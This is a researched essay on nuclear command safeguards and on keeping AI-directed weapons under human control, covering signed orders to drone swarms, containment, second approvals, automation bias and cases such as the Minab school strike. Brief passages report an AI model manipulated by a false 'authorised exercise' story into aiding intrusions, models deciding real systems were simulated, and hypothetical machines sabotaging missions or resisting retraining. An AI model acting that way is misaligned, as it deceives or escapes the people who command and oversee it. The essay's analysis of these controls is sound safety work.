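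A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code released by higher authority. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, whether American or allied troops would use it (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). In an accompanying memorandum, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated the cost at about $23 million and expected crews to finish the work by August 1964.

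Most of the bombs and the longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not be fitted with one quickly, so technicians would cover the socket for the arming plug with an ordinary combination lock. Wiesner had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile so small that there was little room for a lock.

Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks, in order of difficulty:

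- stopping a single disturbed person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle;
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that captured it.

He thought the available locks would probably stop a lone individual and would deter troops from acting without authority. They could not stop captors who had time to work around them. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it. Later designers wanted locks that were much harder to bypass. One, quoted by the computer scientist Bellovin (2004), thought bypassing a lock should be about as hard as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

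Even with a perfect lock, control of a weapon depends on who is allowed to hold the code. Wiesner pointed out that a headquarters at any level could keep the code. In an emergency it could release the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore both the earlier readiness and the earlier risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, its new long-range missile, until a feasibility report was ready.

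Authentication codes verify that a launch order comes from the president, but they do not unlock the weapons. The president carries the codes on a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", and uses them to prove his or her identity to officials at the Pentagon. Without them, someone who could imitate the president's voice could order a nuclear strike.

The two-person rule guards against mistakes and unauthorised acts by the people who handle nuclear weapons. Whenever anyone has access to a weapon, at least two certified people who understand the task must be present, and each must be able to spot a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other. The Department of Defense screens both through medical checks, a review of their personnel files and an interview, and keeps evaluating them afterwards. Screening can miss a disloyal officer, but under the two-person rule that officer would also have to deceive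 or recruit a colleague to misuse a weapon.

### Authority given in advance

Sole authority fails if the president is dead or out of reach. In May 1957 President Eisenhower therefore approved predelegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to use a weapon in stated circumstances. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the detailed instructions. The instructions allowed a few top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe, to use nuclear weapons if a major attack had begun and they could not consult the president in time. Even a conventional invasion that overwhelmed American troops in West Germany could have been enough.

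The instructions limited commanders in several ways. Strategic Air Command's orders, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, referred to a nuclear attack, authenticated through approved procedures, at a time when the Joint Chiefs could not be reached. The draft *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) restricted commanders to the number and size of weapons they needed, and to necessary military targets. They had to report to the president at once, and their authority ended as soon as they could reach him or a successor.

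Eisenhower went over the wording of the instructions himself because he feared a commander might assume the authority to use nuclear weapons through "accident or misinformation". He told officials that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. But American weapons did not yet have coded locks, so all these limits depended on the commanders' obedience.

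Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept Eisenhower's arrangement for delegating nuclear strike approval in advance. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998, citing unnamed sources, that some elements of it still existed. Commanders with this authority also need the codes that unlock the weapons, and no other commander should have those codes, because they would make it possible to fire without authority.

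### Few checks at the top

The American safeguards mostly stop people below the president from acting alone.

| Safeguard | Effect on a subordinate | Effect on the president |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel screening | Removes people who seem unreliable | None, since presidents do not go through it |
| Two-person rule | Forces a plotter to find an accomplice | None, since one person decides |
| Permissive action link | Blocks arming until a code arrives | None, since officers release the code on the president's order |
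| Authentication code | Exposes a false order | Delays a president who has lost the card |
| Emergency conference | Gives senior officers a chance to object | Persuasion only |
| Duty to follow only legal orders | Permits refusal | Officers may refuse in principle, but are likelier to seek changes |

The president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order a nuclear launch. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. His role was to help authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its consequences. According to the Congressional Research Service, doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal.

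Authentication proves who is giving the order but not whether that person is fit to give it. The Federation of American Scientists cites reports that President Clinton lost his codes for months. After the attempt on President Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his code card inside, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish. A spare card would fix these failures of identification, but it would not help if a president were drunk or confused.

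The main argument for the president's sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in half that time, so some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Lawmakers and analysts who want to change sole authority generally accept that nobody could consult Congress in that time, but they argue that a president considering a nuclear strike before any nuclear attack could do so. Recent bills would restrict first use or require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out an order when Congress has not declared war. Drafters of AI rules could sensibly make the same distinction between defending against an incoming attack and deciding to start one.

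China also gives the decision to one person, but unlike the American president, that person holds the authority through a military post that the Communist Party fills. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes a "Chairman Responsibility System", under which only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces, may order a launch. The party's general secretary is now also the chairman, but different people can hold the two posts. Jiang Zemin remained chairman for almost two years after giving up the party leadership in 2002. Software that checks orders would need accurate data on who holds the relevant office, including on the day it changes hands.

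### What obedient machines remove

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that AI could recreate the nuclear problem with conventional weapons by giving a handful of people control of overwhelming force. He wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

In an army, each level of command turns a broad order into narrower ones. An instruction to take an island becomes a course for one ship and a target for one gun crew. The system works because people obey, but they keep a little independence. They may question an order that does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. They may therefore stop a corrupt order from the top before anyone carries it out.

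Automation removes this independence from the bottom up. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs several drones that replace human wingmen. The next step is a lead drone that accepts a general aim, such as suppressing air defences in one sector, and divides the work among a swarm, which moves the human up a level. Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that this change in command and control matters more than the drones themselves, because a swarm can coordinate faster and on a larger scale than people can. In principle, this could continue until one person commands a fully automated force.

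Anyone who controlled that one position would control everything below it. Torges names three threats: a foreign hacker, an insider planning a coup, and the machines, if they make catastrophic mistakes or pursue aims their owners never intended. The danger rises well before the last human leaves, because it depends on how few positions control a decisive share of the force. This concentration can happen without anyone planning it, because armed forces automate to gain capability at lower cost, and each finds it hard to hold back once a rival has automated.

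All this assumes that soldiers sometimes refuse orders. They seldom do, and nuclear crews train to launch on any valid order, but refusal has mattered in coups. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within days. A plotter who needs thousands of people cannot know how many will obey, and that uncertainty is a deterrent even if most of them would. Torges's argument is therefore stronger for coups than for wars abroad, where troops are less likely to recognise an order as illegitimate.

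### Three borrowed safeguards

Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised position can reach, and avoids weaknesses common to all positions. Soundness of command checks the order itself, either by requiring a second party to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

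He expects commanders to accept integrity and containment, which protect their control from intruders. They often resist soundness, which limits their own control and usually requires their agreement. American nuclear history fits this view: Kennedy put locks on weapons held by generals and allies, but no president has accepted a lock that needs someone else's consent. This also weakens the analogy, because the United States has almost no experience of applying soundness to presidents that an AI doctrine could borrow. Resistance should be easier to overcome lower in the chain of command, since a president has good reason to want a second key on a general's drones, as Kennedy had with bombs in Europe.

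### A forged order to 1,000 drones

Suppose a general commands 1,000 armed drones through one lead node, a computer that turns the general's orders into a task for each drone. If a hacker sends the lead node a false order to attack an allied base and the node accepts it, all 1,000 drones attack.

Integrity of command would stop the simplest version of the attack, in which the hacker sends a forged order. The general's device attaches a digital signature, a number calculated from the order and a secret key. The lead node can check signatures but cannot produce them, and it rejects any order without a valid one. The hacker could instead record a genuine order and send it again a week later, after friendly troops have moved into the area. Each order therefore also needs a serial number and an expiry time.

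A hacker who takes over the lead node can skip its check of the general's signature, so every drone has to verify the signature too. But the lead node writes the 1,000 separate tasks, so the general hasn't signed them. One solution is for the general to sign a set of limits, such as an area, a type of target, a time and a maximum number of drones. Each drone would reject any task outside those limits.

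Signatures do not help if a machine will also act on a persuasive story. According to the Modern War Institute, a state-linked group got an AI model to do most of the work of an intrusion against about 30 organisations by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The case was disclosed in November 2025. Shanahan expects adversaries to use fake audio or video of leaders in a crisis. A lead node should therefore treat everything except a signed order only as information, however official it sounds. Integrity of command would still not prevent the general from signing a real order because of a fake video.

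Containment limits the damage when a signature check fails. Suppose a hacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one lead node. With one node, the chance of losing all 1,000 drones is 1%. With ten nodes controlling 100 drones each, the chance that at least one node is taken over rises to about 10%, but the chance of losing all ten through separate attacks is practically zero. The average loss is ten drones in both cases. Containment makes small losses more common but a catastrophe very rare, and most governments would accept that trade.

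As with paired safety checks, a single flaw in software that all ten nodes share would undo this protection. Buying ten different systems would be expensive and make the nodes harder to coordinate. A cheaper compromise is to give each node its own keys and have a different team write the order-checking software for half of them.

To help ensure that a command is sound, a second officer could hold a separate key and approve the order independently. A hacker who had stolen the general's key would then need the second officer's key too. The second officer might also question an order to attack an ally, even if its signature was valid.

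### An unlawful order from the real commander

*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical general who is planning a coup and commands a corps of autonomous vehicles and drones through an AI. The general tells the AI that foreign agents have compromised the government, and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon and to disperse protesters.

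If the general with 1,000 drones gave this order, it would pass every integrity check, because the signature is real. Strong authentication would help the plot, because it would stop loyal officers from sending the drones a false recall. Containment would help only if it applied to the general as well as to the lead nodes. If the general were one of ten commanders who each controlled 100 drones, the general would need nine accomplices to use the whole force.

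Soundness of command is the only safeguard aimed directly at a general who orders drones to attack targets on home territory. The drones could be programmed to reject any target there unless an official outside the general's chain of command had also signed the order. A drone could apply this rule without legal reasoning, by checking its position and whether the second signature is valid, but its navigation would have to resist tampering.

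In Davidson's harder version of the case, the general produces a memorandum concluding that the deployment is lawful. It was sent through verified channels from the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The AI finds the reasoning unsound but does not know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. Obeying may assist a coup, but refusing would mean that the AI has put its own reading of the law above that of the proper authority.

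Thousands of soldiers facing the same dilemma would reach different conclusions, but a thousand copies of one model would probably all reach the same one. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes a related problem, "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who rely on shared models lose the variety of judgment needed to notice what those models miss. Training a machine to refuse unlawful orders would therefore replace many partial checks with one large one. Requiring a second person to authorize the order is a better way to handle disputed cases, provided the second person does not owe their job to the first.

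### Speed and lost contact

A computer can check a signature in a few thousandths of a second or less, so enforcing integrity of command adds almost no delay. This answers the objection commanders will raise, that locks slow down a force that has to act fast. Wiesner made a similar point in 1962, when he noted that a headquarters could send the code wherever it could send the order to fire.

The main delay comes from finding a second person to approve the order. A force can reduce it by asking for approval once, when it releases the swarm, instead of before each shot. It could also exempt defensive guns from this requirement, as the Pentagon already exempts many of them from senior review. The greater risk is that commanders will ask for every second approval in advance as soon as a crisis begins. Wiesner's nuclear locks allowed this kind of early release when unauthorised use was most likely.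 A doctrine should therefore specify who may grant the second approval early and when that early approval ends.

Drones also lose contact with their commanders, because jamming is routine in war. Eisenhower's instructions are a useful model because they stated their conditions, limited the weapons and targets, and expired as soon as contact resumed. A drone that hunts radars could likewise keep operating without a link, but only against radars, within the area specified in its signed order, and until a set time.

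A drone's powers should stay the same or shrink when its link fails. Under predelegation, Eisenhower's commanders gained authority when they lost contact with the president, and the Soviet Union later built a partly automatic version of this idea, called Perimeter. If drones gained authority in the same way, an enemy could trigger the change by jamming them, and a plotter could do so by cutting a cable. This rule has a military drawback, since the drone may miss a target that moves outside its area. No one can call the drone back if the enemy surrenders while the link is down, which is a reason to keep the time limit short.

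### Machines that refuse

The objection to letting machines refuse orders is the most serious of the three, because a weapon that can disobey its owner for good reasons can also do so for bad ones. An enemy could paint red crosses on its tanks to make drones hold their fire. A system with aims of its own could sabotage a mission and claim to be refusing on moral grounds. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the models convinced themselves that real computers were simulated, and a model could use similar reasoning to conclude that a lawful order was illegal.

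Refusal rules also give power to the people who write them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that greater autonomy moves human authority to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorisation, and spreads it so widely that command becomes less coherent. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* takes a more favourable view, arguing that a well-designed system can apply the rules of engagement more consistently than one person under pressure. In both accounts, designers hold much of the control. A vendor able to switch off a system could also block an order, despite being outside the chain of command.

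Nobody has yet shown that a machine can apply ethical principles dependably in battle. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* treats it as an open question whether autonomous command systems could do so under stress or deliberate attack, and how anyone would verify it. A cautious doctrine would let a machine refuse an order only on grounds that testers can check, such as a missing signature, a forbidden area or too many drones for one order. The machine could then only decline to act and report to a named officer, and could not take other steps such as warning the press, disabling other units or resisting retraining. Some unlawful orders would pass these checks, and human officers would have to catch them.

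An AI that always obeyed the law could still allow a dangerous concentration of power. In another of Davidson's cases, set well into the future, thousands of officers each direct a different part of an automated military. An AI then receives a lawful order to connect all the parts to a single terminal. Whoever held that terminal, including a thief, could direct the entire force. The AI would have no legal ground for refusing, so only a limit already in place on how much of the force one terminal may command would prevent this. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be a natural place to apply such a limit. Setting the limit would be easier before the command starts operating than after a commander has come to rely on a single terminal.

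## Human judgment over the use of force

A properly authorized order can still be a mistake, as when a general orders the bombing of a warehouse because a program has labelled it a barracks. Governments usually respond to this danger by promising that a human will make the decision, as China and the United States did for nuclear weapons in November 2024. The value of that promise depends on what the human knows and whether they could realistically refuse.

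### Four phrases for human control

Officials and analysts use four phrases for human control, often interchangeably. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Tan matches these roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. Both phrases describe the person's role in the process, so an inspector could check whether a weapon fits either one by looking at its controls and operating rules.

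"Meaningful human control" describes the quality of the decision. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the UN debate in 2013. It usually means that a person understands the weapon and the situation well enough to be responsible for the result, but states have never agreed on a definition. "Appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09, is looser. According to Tan, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. It does not require constant control of the weapon, so a commander could exercise the judgment well before the attack by deciding where and when to release it.

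The same weapon can be described as having a person on the loop or in the loop. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop because the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. The difference depends largely on how a force chooses to use the drone, and a rival could not tell which way it was being used by watching it fly.

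### The tanks scatter

Tan describes a case that tests all four phrases. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. The Pentagon lets an operator select a "particular formation of enemy tanks" as a single target, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous at launch. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may then hunt them down one by one.

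In the 20 minutes before launch alone, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can cover 10 kilometres, so the missing tanks could be anywhere in an area of at least 314 square kilometres. That area may also contain abandoned or friendly tanks, and the drones may be unable to tell which tanks belonged to the original group. The commander approved an attack on one formation in one place, but the drones would now attack any tank in the area.

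| Standard | Would hunting the scattered tanks meet it? |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | On paper, because a person approved the group; no, if the rules require approval of each tank |
| Human on the loop | Only if the operator still has a link and can follow many attacks at once |
| Meaningful human control | Probably not, because the commander does not know what else is in the area |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Unclear, because the Pentagon has not said how tightly it defines a target group |

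Tan thinks the hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm then attacked unlawfully. A doctrine could settle the matter in advance by making an approval lapse when the facts behind it change. The commander might approve attacks on up to twelve tanks within one kilometre of a point for the next 30 minutes. If the drones found only three tanks there, they could attack those three but would need fresh approval to search outside that area. Jamming might make fresh approval impossible, and the other nine tanks would escape. That is a real military disadvantage, but the commander would know about it before launch and could choose a different weapon.

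### Two false alarms

The best-known cases of people overruling a machine come from nuclear warning. On 9 November 1979, a training tape in the live warning computer made screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon show a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false.

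Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that Petrov is the kind of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop.

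The American officers could doubt their screens because they had a second source of information, unaffected by the tape. Petrov had less information, since radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. But he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. He had also trained as an engineer, and later said that colleagues with a purely military background might have passed the warning on. In both countries, the officers had a few minutes to think, and their job was to judge the alarm before anyone acted on it.

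These famous cases are weaker evidence for human judgment than they appear. Petrov later admitted he had been far from certain, and he would have mistaken a small real attack for a false alarm. The historical record also contains only false alarms that somebody caught, since one that nobody caught could have started a nuclear war.

### Why most alarms are false

Arithmetic was on Petrov's side. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the system should face one attack, which it will very probably catch, and raise about 100 false alarms. An alarm is therefore genuine only about 1% of the time:

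P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

The result is so low because attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Changing one assumption at a time shows what would make an alarm more believable.

| Assumption | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|
| One system, as above | 1% |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 9% |
| A second, fully independent system also raises an alarm | 91% |
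| A second system agrees, but a tenth of each system's false alarms have a shared cause | 9% |
| A crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

A second system helps far more than a large improvement to the first, provided the two are independent. An officer has to know about politics as well as sensors because, as the last row shows, the same signal is much more credible during a crisis. That is also when frightened people are most ready to believe it.

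AI could make false alarms rarer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, was developing in 2024 to discard false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could spot a faulty sensor from odd patterns in its readings. A tenfold improvement would be real progress, but ten alarms out of eleven would still be false. False alarms would come about every 27 years instead of every three, so most officers would never have seen the system fail and would have less reason to doubt it.

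Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to calculate the risk of the whole chain from sensor to launch. They borrow the event tree, a diagram used in regulating nuclear power stations to trace an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose an AI produces false threat data once a year. If automatic checks miss the error 1 time in 100, officers miss it 1 time in 100, and leaders then order a launch 1 time in 100, the chance of an accidental launch is one in a million a year. Saltini and Pan suggest one in ten million as a possible limit. If the officers instead accept the false data half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 20,000, even though there is still a human in the loop.

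Saltini and Pan concede that the method is weakest on human and organisational factors, and that states may be unable to calculate the risk with any confidence. The number that matters most to a promise of human control is therefore one of the hardest to know, though psychologists have measured it in simpler settings.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to miss problems it has not flagged. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and all had gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed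 the recommendation about 65% of the time.

Professional experience does not necessarily keep people from trusting a false automated warning. In a 1998 study, Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine-fire warning. Every pilot who received it shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds later remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared.

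In 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after receiving advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended slightly to distrust it, while people who knew a little trusted it too much. This excess trust levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more likely to trust AI too much than if they had taken no course.

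Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. These rates depend heavily on the task, and a student's behavior in a simulator is a poor guide to how an officer would behave when approving an air strike. The officer may take more care because lives are at stake, but will also be more tired and under more pressure to hurry.

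### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that the officers said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. Some described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. Keating summarises the reporting as claiming that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp". The officers also said that the army knew the system made mistakes in about 10% of cases. If these figures are right, the list could have included about 3,700 people by mistake.

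The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

In both accounts a human approves each target, so they disagree mainly about how much work that person did. Outsiders cannot check this. A log of how long each review took and how many targets the reviewers rejected would settle much of the dispute, and any force that uses such a system could keep one.

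### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) places the school inside the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological armed force. The building had once been part of the base, but Iran had fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade earlier.

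Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The Associated Press reports that Iranian state media gave a total of 168. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says the same media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

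The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", but in July said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause. The available evidence points strongly to American forces. An official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) in March that the Pentagon's initial inquiry appeared to find American forces responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

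Reporters have worked out much of how the mistake happened. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its record.

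A more serious allegation is that commanders had a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three anonymous CNN sources, who said that the targeting software contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence and that senior officers bypassed the alerts for "expediency".

AI's role in the school strike is disputed. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is the main American targeting software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the system helped identify top-priority targets in Iran, but that does not show that it proposed the school as a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame human analysts. They say the base would have come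 from a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, describes a later Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. It says the officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated imagery and staff cuts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. GZERO Media cautions that people now blame AI for disasters even without evidence that anyone used it.

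These accounts are compatible if AI contributed mainly by speeding up the strikes. People had left the wrong entry in the database years before the war. But American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, in a barrage Maven helped coordinate, and that pace gave reviewers less chance to catch an old error.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information and refresh old targets more thoroughly before a strike. Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide. Maven also cannot correct errors in the official database. If CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings and ignored them.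 New warnings will help only if somebody has to resolve each one before the strike goes ahead.

The Pentagon has been slow to share what it learned. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced it. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that officials would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. Officials had not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. By contrast, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a 2021 drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul.

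### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this on CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were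 already in the air. Officials called off the operation after looking at the underlying intelligence.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The military could check the first claim, but the second is a guess, because China might only have protested a boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command had no immediate comment. The story therefore rests on anonymous sources, but no official has publicly denied it in these accounts.

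If the account is accurate, people made every formal decision. An analyst issued the intelligence report, and commanders prepared the operation. The second use of AI caused much of the harm because it made a chatbot's mistake look like a finished intelligence product. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts always left out their uncertainty, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

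This problem is fairly easy to remedy. Any report that uses AI could mark the AI-generated claims and attach the original documents, which a second analyst could check before anyone launches an aircraft. CNN found no single standard across the military for verifying what AI produces.

### The case that AI reduces error

People also make dangerous mistakes with older equipment. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own fighters over the Red Sea and fired at another. According to Air Force Times (2025), observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and wrongly assumed that the data link and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working. A program that compared the ship's picture of nearby aircraft with the flight schedule might have caught the mistake, but the crew's trust in faulty equipment was also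 a kind of automation bias.

Minab supports the case for AI in one respect. Albergotti points out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Software can check thousands of buildings this way overnight, which tired analysts cannot do.

The evidence from actual targeting is much less encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no sign that the software had reduced it. This does not show that AI caused the rise, because Washington also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below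 30%. AI has improved greatly since then, so those numbers are a poor guide to what Maven can do now, but they show that a force may adopt a tool for its speed while the tool is still less accurate than the people it helps.

The risk depends largely on the job a force gives the software. A program that proposes targets can add wrong ones faster than people can check them, while a program that only questions targets people have already chosen cannot put a school on the list. Its false warnings take time to review. Its misses should leave the force no worse off, unless reviewers stop looking because the program has flagged nothing. The students in Skitka's study made that mistake, so a checking program should supplement human review, not shorten it.

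### What would make control real

A reviewer first needs time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene. For many targets, the time available for review depends on how many reviewers a force chooses to assign. If two people each spend half an hour on every target, 1,000 targets take 1,000 hours of work, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. A force able to hit 1,000 targets in a day can find 125 people. For a fixed site like the base in Minab, reviewers can also do most of the work before the war starts, then check a recent image just before the strike. For a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, the useful human decision is instead when to switch it on and where it may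 fire.

Reviewers also need information that did not pass through the program they are reviewing. For a building, this could be a recent image and a public map. Lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals are also useful, because the people who maintain them are not looking for targets. A Pentagon office was updating its lists, but Hegseth cut its staff and the work stopped, a former branch chief there told the Associated Press.

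Training should include practice at catching the machine's mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to write down the reasoning behind their decisions, rehearse challenging the software and stay able to work without it. A force could also plant false targets among the real ones, with a separate lock to prevent anyone from striking them. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to catch about 300 false targets in a row to show that they miss fewer than 1 in 100. Commanders could then use the measured miss rate for the human step in Saltini and Pan's event tree, and slow the work down when the rate rose.

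The hardest condition to meet is authority to refuse, because it depends on what happens to people who use it. Petrov received a reprimand, officially for failing to fill in his logbook. Cohen describes how the White House and Hegseth grew angry with the Defense Intelligence Agency's leaders in 2025, after its assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president. The agency's director later lost his job. A junior analyst who knows this may hesitate to delay a strike on the first day of a war. A doctrine could require any commander who overrides a reviewer's objection to do so in writing and send a copy to an office outside the chain of command.

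The article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes a stronger check that would require the military, after grave civilian harm, to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. A pause in all operations would be hard to accept in wartime, and an enemy might try to provoke one by placing civilians near its bases. A narrower rule could pause only the kind of strike that failed. After Minab, that rule would have barred strikes on any fixed site until someone had looked at a current picture of it.

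## Control when private companies make the system

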